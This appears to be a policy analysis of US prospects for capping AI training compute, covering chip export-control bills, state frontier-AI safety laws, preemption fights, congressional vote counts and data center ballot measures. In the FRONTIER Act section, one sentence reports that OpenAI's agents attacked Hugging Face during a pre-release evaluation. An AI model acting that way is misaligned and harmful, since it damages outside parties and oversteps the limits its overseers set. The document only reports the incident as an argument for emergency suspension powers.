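Burgum, Fetterman and Sacks want the fastest possible American build-out. Other hawks care most about keeping chips out of China. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Fox News, "We are arming China by selling these chips," according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Many politicians want both, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, who rejected a construction moratorium because of China and also backs tighter controls on chip exports. The two aims conflict when an American company wants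 to sell chips to China.

The former congressman in Townhall argues for selling chips to China. In 1998 he voted to classify commercial satellites as munitions, which put them under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He expects chip controls to have the same effect, because customers who build on Huawei's chips will be hard to win back, and American companies will lose sales that pay for research.

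Hawks who favour denying China advanced chips respond by citing testimony that export controls have slowed China's chip progress. Bessent's account of the weak orders also supports their case. If Chinese companies bought few H200s when they could get licences, a ban would cost Nvidia little, and Huawei would have much of its home market even without one.

People who want to deny China chips already accept most of the premises behind a domestic compute cap. They think that compute determines what a developer can do, that a law can set thresholds based on chip performance, and that officials can track hardware and license its use. They apply these ideas only to China because they want to protect the American lead, which limits on China widen and limits on American developers narrow. Both effects matter more to someone who firmly believes that compute decides the race, so a committed chip hawk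 may be harder to win over to a unilateral cap than a senator who has never thought about chips.

Elizabeth Warren is an exception because she sponsors a chip bill with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and has also backed a pause on advanced AI in the United States. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez construction bill also combines export controls with domestic limits, though its export ban would apply to allies as well as China.

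### The chip bills in the defence authorisation

Three bills would turn parts of this export policy into law. Their supporters attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy.

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors include |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and curb Chinese use of advanced chips in data centers abroad | Banks, Warren |
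| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Bill Foster (Democrat), Bill Huizenga (Republican) |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls to their companies | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got a similar measure by Banks removed from the NDAA. Banks says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. This year the Senate's version contained all three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), while the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable.

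Then Huang lost much of his influence. The New York Times reported in late October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to him was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. Huang acknowledged an affair but says he never believed she was a spy. China denies that she was one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

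Congressional leaders from both parties then supported the restrictions. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to stay in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

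Both bills changed as they advanced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, 42 to 2. That version gave Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, which would have been a weak check because the president could veto the resolution. The later version bans sales outright. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The MATCH Act became milder. An earlier draft would have forbidden companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the later version would let them do so with American permission.

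The bills show that Congress can agree on a binding limit on compute over the objections of the richest company in the industry, but they are much less encouraging for a domestic limit. Overcoming Nvidia's opposition took a spy scandal and a bill that Congress felt it had to pass, even though Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. A domestic training cap would threaten the main business of several companies at once, with no comparable scandal to weaken their opposition.

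The Chip Security Act could still help supporters of a cap, because regulators enforcing a training ceiling would need similar tools to track chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, called tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. The industry may now find it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

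### A cap with tighter export controls

Hawks sometimes say they would accept a slowdown if America were further ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took this position in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that a larger lead gives them "breathing room".

Export controls could lengthen the time Chinese developers would need to catch up if the United States capped its training runs. Suppose that American training runs stopped growing when Chinese developers were seven months behind. At fivefold annual growth, seven months is a factor of 5^(7/12), or about 2.6, in training compute. Chinese developers growing at the same rate would close the gap in seven months. If export controls held them to 2.5-fold annual growth, they would need about a year, and at 1.6-fold growth, the limit Nardo proposed for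 the whole world, about two years. This rough estimate leaves out better algorithms, which both sides would go on finding.

Tighter export controls could make a pause of up to a year tolerable by the hawks' standards. Under a permanent ceiling, the controls would protect the American lead only if they stopped Chinese compute growth entirely. A cap on yearly growth would be easier to defend, because the United States would keep its lead as long as the controls held Chinese growth at or below the American rate.

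The hawks can reply that controls have leaked before and depend on officials who may not want to enforce them. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer told lawmakers that the company had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the conditions the government planned to attach to H200 sales. Nvidia then passed their comments to the government. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their edits, but a senator would have good reason to doubt that the next rules would hold. Tests of released models also can't reveal a secret Chinese project.

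Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds another weakness in the hawks' offer. Several people in Washington told her that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concludes that anxiety about China, more than measured capability, drives the demand to get further ahead first, and that it could become a permanent excuse for refusing any limit.

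A sponsor could test the offer by writing a number into the bill, for example by letting the ceiling rise whenever CAISI found that the gap between US and Chinese models had fallen below six months. Hawks would still worry that the measurement came too late, since a developer needs months to prepare and finish a large training run, but they would have to argue about a specific figure, which they can now avoid.

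### The administration's voluntary accord

Trump opposes both a domestic cap and global rules. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he called AI almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed care, and said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He has been less hawkish on chips than his talk of winning suggests. He put off tougher limits before the summit because, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He has also suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips have replaced them.

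Trump prefers companies to make promises, as they did in March about their data centers' electricity. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that he described it as a way for the firms to police themselves. The accord is not legally binding, and none of those three commitments limits compute.

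Casar had criticised this approach a few days earlier, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The accord may still help the administration, because senators who oppose a cap can cite it as action already under way.

### A limit both countries accept

The race argument fails if China accepts the same limit. Casar says some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. If that is their real objection, they should support a cap once such an agreement exists.

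So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council announced the same arrangement but called it an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

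None of this restricts training, and Xi has not publicly asked for a restriction. He called for closer coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same article reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule on renting chips abroad. China might therefore want controls on its access to compute removed in exchange for accepting a ceiling, and Congress is about to write some of those controls into law.

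The two sides would also disagree about where to set the limit. If both accepted a cap of 10²⁷ operations per training run, American developers would probably reach it first and have to stop scaling up, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up. American hawks would see an equal cap as giving up the lead. They would prefer one that let Americans train larger models, but China would have little reason to sign it. A possible compromise is to cap training runs equally but not limit the number of chips, so that the United States kept its advantage in running models for customers and the military.

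Congress could pass an American cap now but have it take effect only when China adopted a comparable one. None of the three federal bills on data centers and advanced models works this way. If China refused, American developers would lose nothing, which would answer the objection Casar reports. Supporters of a cap who think the danger is urgent would dislike letting China decide when it starts. A conditional cap might appeal to the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members of both parties formed in November to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

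Any joint limit would need a way to catch cheating. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He is the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and would be in line to lead it in January if Democrats keep the committee. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors find exported American chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing. It also wouldn't apply to Huawei's chips, so it would cover a smaller share of China's compute as Huawei's output grows.

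## How legislatures have voted, 2024 to 2026

No American legislature appears to have held a floor vote on capping training compute, but since 2024 legislators have voted on safety duties for the largest AI developers, on whether federal law should override state AI laws, and on who pays for data centers' electricity. A vote commits a politician more than a speech does, so these votes are a better guide to which alliances would hold. They can still mislead, because party leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and a lopsided tally often includes members who joined the winning side once they knew the outcome.

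### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

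The bill would have let developers train models of any size if they managed those risks. The industry opposed it, although no model with a public compute estimate had reached the threshold for coverage when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Safety groups sponsored it, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Residents who oppose data centers played no visible part.

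To win over the industry, Wiener dropped a proposed state regulator, replaced criminal penalties for lying about compliance with civil ones, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI stayed opposed and argued that the federal government should set such rules.

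The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it by more than three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that thresholds based on compute and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. His objection would apply more strongly to a cap on training compute, which forbids a model for its size alone. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

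Twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which protect performers from digital replicas made without their consent. The union had far more bargaining power on its members' work than on frontier safety, where it lost.

Some of the bill's opponents have since changed their positions substantially. Khanna cosponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and plans a federal bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two years earlier, he had opposed a state bill that included audits. Votes from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would do now.

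### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act gave up

After vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill. The group's report focused mainly on transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Wiener dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to a tenth of the cost of the compute used to train the model,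 so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for any covered model.

New York took a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, by wide margins. That version included a ban on releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's SB 53, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added a state oversight office.

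| Measure | Models or developers covered | Could it block a release? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes, for unreasonable risk | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, most duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes, for unreasonable risk | Hochul required changes |
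| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | No | Signed, December 2025, amended in 2026 |

These measures all used 10²⁶ operations to decide whom to cover, and none capped compute. Both governors eliminated the clause that came nearest to a prohibition, and both are Democrats whose party controls the legislature. A third Democratic governor, Janet Mills of Maine, vetoed a construction moratorium in 2026. Governors answer to a whole state's economy and hear from its employers, so a president of either party might well resist a cap for similar reasons. Hochul later went further on data centers than she had on models, ordering a one-year pause on new ones.

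### The votes against preemption

The most one-sided vote on AI was the Senate's 2025 vote to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans could have passed the ban alone, since a budget bill needs only a majority. *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (Duffy, 2025) reports that Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee had tied federal money for internet infrastructure to states' compliance with the ban.

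Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 50 votes plus the vice president's, so they could lose three and still win. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels. Marsha Blackburn became the fourth when she abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied on the issue, told Woolf that by one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren’t there".

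The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, to strike the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Cruz, the clause's main defender, voted to remove it, so the tally exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. A better estimate of the alliance's size is the whole Democratic caucus and about four Republicans.

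Those four had little in common beyond the vote. Paul is a libertarian who generally opposes federal regulation, so he would object to a federal ceiling on training at least as much as he did to a federal ban on state laws. Blackburn went on to propose federal testing of models. Only Hawley has called for a halt, and his applies to data center buildings. Soon after the vote, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," and added that it was harder to say what they did want.

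Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill and Trump pressed them to do so. Governors and dozens of state attorneys general objected, and negotiators left it out of the text they released in December. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill helps it only if its opponents would rather accept it than delay the bill, and too many members of both parties were ready to object.

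On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged onerous. That revived the financial pressure in the clause the Senate had removed. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" it considered too burdensome, according to the Los Angeles Times.

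The alliance has been effective as a blocking coalition. It has stopped preemption in Congress twice, with different members doing the work each time, without its members having to agree on a compute threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act and the price of preemption

The administration and much of the industry want federal preemption of state AI laws and need Democratic votes to get it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It offered a trade, combining a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development with independent audits, whistleblower protection and many workforce programmes.

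The draft covers models above 10²⁶ operations and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves open whether that later compute counts. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer who expected enormous benefits could pass the test with a quite dangerous model. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reject this kind of cost-benefit reasoning because they think no benefit would justify the risk.

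Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced the same month, would go further in one respect. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, which makes it the most promising bill in Congress for creating a legal power to stop a training run.

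The power would be narrow, because the secretary would have to find that one company's activity posed an imminent danger, while a ceiling would apply to every company in advance. A half-trained model rarely poses an imminent risk. The case for imminent danger is stronger when a company uses a model internally, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before release. The secretary also serves the president, so the power might go unused under Trump.

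Even this coalition is now under strain. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may move ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Both changes should please safety advocates and the states, but they give the industry much less of what it wanted. Democrats may therefore bring to a vote a different bill from the one its Republican cosponsors agreed to support.

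The House members who formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November also prefer this middle ground. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas chair the caucus, which began with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to write and advance AI bills and to advise Congress when a system malfunctions, but joining does not commit members to a particular limit.

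### Who has signed the bills that would stop something

The bills that would impose a halt have far fewer sponsors and, as far as the public record shows, no Republican ones. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House bill to halt data center construction in June 2026 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By one press count in November, 22 members of Congress supported the bill, about 4% of the 535 and roughly a tenth of House Democrats if all 22 sit in the House.

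Cosponsor lists miss some support. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national halt the day after Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill. Members-elect can't cosponsor bills until January. The lists can also overstate support, because signing a bill that leaders will never bring to the floor carries little risk. Some of the 22 might hesitate if their votes could stop construction. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March.

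The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has an even thinner record. Its named supporters include Sanders, Greg Casar, Khanna and Yassamin Ansari. The House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither that committee nor the Senate Commerce Committee had brought the bill to a vote by early December.

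Some newcomers will add to the numbers. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has built on the Sanders-Casar proposal with a framework that would ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. Wiener, now a representative-elect, knows the subject better than almost anyone in the new Congress. In his published agenda, he calls for transparency, independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection, which is close to what he tried to pass in California. He does not propose a compute cap there.

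### Who pays for electricity

In 2026, legislators agreed most widely on electricity costs, an issue that also led to one of the year's angriest votes. On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, whose stated aim is to make technology companies pay for the new energy infrastructure their data centers need. The next day Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse.

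Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the House-passed bill, saying it fell short, and asked the Senate to pass his own, the GRID Savings Act. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected to that bill minutes later, although both parties said they wanted to solve the same problem (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*).

Husted's bill got 57 votes to advance in the Senate on September 30, three short of the number needed. Four Democrats voted with the Republicans: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The text would have required state utility regulators only to consider making companies pay, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. When a reporter asked why House Democrats had supported it, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said, "We don't vote for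 frauds."

Schumer's point about the text was fair, but Democrats in the two chambers also faced different choices. Seven weeks before an election, House members had little reason to vote against a bill named for ratepayer protection. Senate Democrats had enough votes to block the bill and deny Husted a victory. The 417 House votes are good evidence that members feared voters' anger over power bills, but they don't show much about whether members would impose costs on anyone.

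After the election, the Senate passed a stricter version as part of a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, had written the bill with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Ten days later the Senate passed it 62 to 33, with 11 fewer votes in favour. The 62 included 14 Democrats and one independent, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

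The House followed on December 1, passing the bill 249 to 176. Forty-six Democrats voted yes, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed the bill two days later.

The deal was faster federal permits in return for rules on who pays for the grid. Agencies will generally have 120 days after finishing an environmental review to decide on a project, and opponents will have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits. According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, the law directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, to make data centers pay their share of the existing grid and the extra cost of serving them. State regulators still set most household rates, so household bills could rise if those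 regulators passed costs on differently.

Unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel companies supported the permitting reform law, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, praised the law for "the toughest restrictions on data centers" and more than 100,000 union jobs, Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026) reports. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, said the bill would release "a flood of natural gas for data centers".

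The law probably hurts the prospects for a compute limit more than it helps. It makes large sites easier to power, and its charges are small compared with the price of the chips. It also partly meets Hawley's condition for lifting his proposed construction halt, which gives him less reason to hold out. Because the changes apply to federal reviews, towns should still be able to refuse a zoning change, as Howell Township was ready to do. But environmental groups, which have lobbied harder in Washington for a construction halt than the rest of the coalition, lost to the unions and to a fifth of the House Democrats they count on.

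### The count for January 2027

According to Lau and colleagues' December 1 count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 and at least 259 House seats to 173, with three House seats unassigned. The first case assumes that every Democrat, and the independents who sit with them, would support a limit and that everyone would vote.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Difference |
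|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 41 to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

Whichever way the three unassigned seats go, the House gap would be at least 28. To override a veto, Democrats would need votes from about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans.

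Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule, since a majority of senators can change how the Senate applies its rules. With 56 seats, they could lose five of their own votes and still do it without the vice president. That would get a limit to Trump's desk, but he could veto it. The Senate couldn't remove the two-thirds requirement for overriding him, because it is in the Constitution. Until January 2029, the rule change would be useful mainly for forcing him to veto the limit publicly.

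A limit would need either a large Republican defection or a bill that also contains something Trump wants enough to sign it. He signed the permitting law, which most Democrats in Congress had voted against, and called it a historic achievement. On AI, his clearest request to Congress has been for preemption. Democrats might get audits and an emergency power from him in return, but they are unlikely to get a ceiling on training, because he and the companies want preemption to remove constraints.

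Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, would decide how much floor time to spend on a bill that Trump would veto. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. Without a panel, a compute cap would probably pass through several committees, and the chair of any of them could delay it.

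### When Democrats divide

No recent vote suggests that all Democrats would support a limit. The permitting law gives a rough idea of how they divide when unions and business are on the same side. Fifteen of the 47 members of the Senate Democratic caucus, about a third, voted for it, as did 46 of the 211 House Democrats who voted, about 22%. If the same shares of the larger 2027 caucuses opposed a limit, about 203 House Democrats would support it, 15 short of a majority. About 38 members of the Senate caucus would support it, so they would need 22 Republicans just to end debate.

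This is an illustration, not a forecast. The permitting bill was mostly about energy, and a senator could vote for more power lines and still want a ceiling on training. Whitehouse defended it as a way to lower energy bills and advance climate policy. The comparison fits a construction halt better, since the building trades have less reason to fight a training ceiling. A ceiling would instead face the China argument, which John Fetterman of Pennsylvania has already used against the construction halt. Without him, Democrats would be five votes short of ending debate.

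Broad scepticism about AI doesn't determine how a senator would vote. Newsweek scores members of Congress on AI from one (most sceptical) to five, based on their statements and records. Warnock scores 1.7 and Richard Blumenthal just under 2, so both rate as more sceptical than Hawley, who scores 2. Yet Warnock voted for Husted's optional bill, and neither he nor Blumenthal is on record supporting a cap.

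Republican votes are scarcer. Even with every Democrat, a sponsor needs four Republicans to end debate, and no Republican senator publicly supports a ceiling on training. Trahan's difficulty with Obernolte suggests why that may not change. When Democrats strengthen a bill, they risk losing the Republicans who made it bipartisan.

The bills that would restrict training least have drawn the most support. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would not have restricted training, got 417 votes in the House. The FRONTIER Act, which would allow a training run to be stopped in an emergency, has 11 cosponsors from both parties. The bill that would pause training has no Republican cosponsors. Congressional leaders have never allowed a floor vote on the stricter bills, so this comparison could understate their support, but a cap would be close to passing only if it understated that support by a very large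 amount.

If Trahan's bill reaches the floor, the members who defeated preemption will have to choose between federal safety rules and state authority. Those who care most about AI safety could accept some federal override in return for audits and an emergency power to suspend development. Those who voted to protect their states' authority would have reason to refuse, even if the override applied only to weaker state laws. They could all vote the same way in July 2025 because the Senate was deciding only whether to strike the preemption clause.

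## Elections and ballot measures, 2025 and 2026

Opponents of data centers won almost every local vote on them in November 2026, and the issue probably helped some Democrats in bigger races. But the ballot measures were about buildings, power and permits, and none appears to have proposed limiting the training of AI models. The results are therefore better evidence of support for a construction halt than for a compute cap.

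### Power prices in 2025

In November 2025 Democrats won elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey after campaigning on electricity prices. In Georgia, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard unseated two Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets Georgia Power's rates and had approved several increases. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, the state with the most data centers, after saying that data centers should pay their fair share for power. Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey after promising to freeze utility rates.

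Georgia's race came closest to a vote on power prices alone, since the commissioners mainly set rates. The result is still not clear evidence of how voters felt about data centers, because Georgians were also paying for two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that had cost far more than planned.

In New Jersey, Sherrill's margin of victory came from voters who were less worried about electricity. Good Morning America (2025) reported that about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, and that these voters split roughly evenly between her and the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli. CBS News (2025) reported that Ciattarelli won them. WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy’s still the main thing* (2025) describes a separate survey of 4,336 registered voters in the state, which also found that about six in ten worried about utility bills. Sherrill won about 57% of the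 vote overall, so if the worried voters split evenly, about two-thirds of everyone else must have backed her.

This is probably because New Jersey already had a Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, whom people could blame for their power bills. Voters who called property taxes a major problem also split evenly, while the rest favored Sherrill by a wide margin. In Georgia and Virginia, where Republicans were in charge, complaints about power bills seem to have helped Democrats. If voters punish whoever is in office, the Democrats' advantage on power prices may not last, because they now hold 30 governorships, by Lau and colleagues' count.

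### How many measures passed

The first local vote of 2026 to restrict data centers was on April 7 in Port Washington, Wisconsin. There, 66% of voters backed requiring voter approval for any tax increment financing district above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In such a district, a city pays for a project's roads and pipes and recovers the money from the higher property taxes that follow. In June, Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, was on course to ban data centers permanently, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

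An April edition of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the year. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in ten states decided 41 such measures on November 3 alone, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

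Other reports give different totals, mostly because they counted at different times. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* is one source of the figure of 33 out of 45. That figure is a partial count from the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot early on November 4, when six more restrictions were leading and five places had posted no results.

The number 33 has a different meaning in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, where a second tracker sorts 46 measures into 33 that would limit data centers and 13 that would permit them. Voters were passing all 33 and defeating 11 of the 13, for a total of 44 results against data centers. Rosebud Consulting reached the same total, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

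| Count | Reported by | Measures | Results favouring limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, final | National Law Review | 41 | 40 |
| Data Centers on the Ballot, early November 4 | Engadget | 45 | 33, with six more leading |
| Rosebud Consulting | Fox 2 Detroit | 45 | 44 |
| Ballotpedia, all of 2026 to November 4 | Chen | At least 50, of which 47 decided | 46 |

Ballotpedia's count is the best to use because it covers the whole year and separates decided measures from pending ones. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that, by this count, the side that wanted limits on data centers won 46 of the 47 decided measures. Ballotpedia normally follows local measures only in the largest cities, state capitals, California and Virginia, but it tracks data centers as a separate topic, so its list includes towns as small as Harwood. It also records which side the outcome favoured, so a "no"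 to a zoning change that would have allowed a data center counts as a win for limits.

Ballotpedia and CNBC found 21 measures in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, while WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports 18 communities. The higher figure appears to be a count of ballot questions rather than towns. Wilmington, one of the 18, voted on four separate zoning changes, which accounts for the difference.

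The remaining disagreement is probably over which measures qualify. The measure that failed in Harwood would have required public hearings for large industrial projects of any kind. One of the Kansas measures was a ban on a type of battery storage, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

### What the measures restrict

Outside Harwood, some data center measures banned construction outright, but others set size limits, paused approvals for 180 days, required a public vote on new projects, or only advised officials to act. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates these results by reporting that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned projects.

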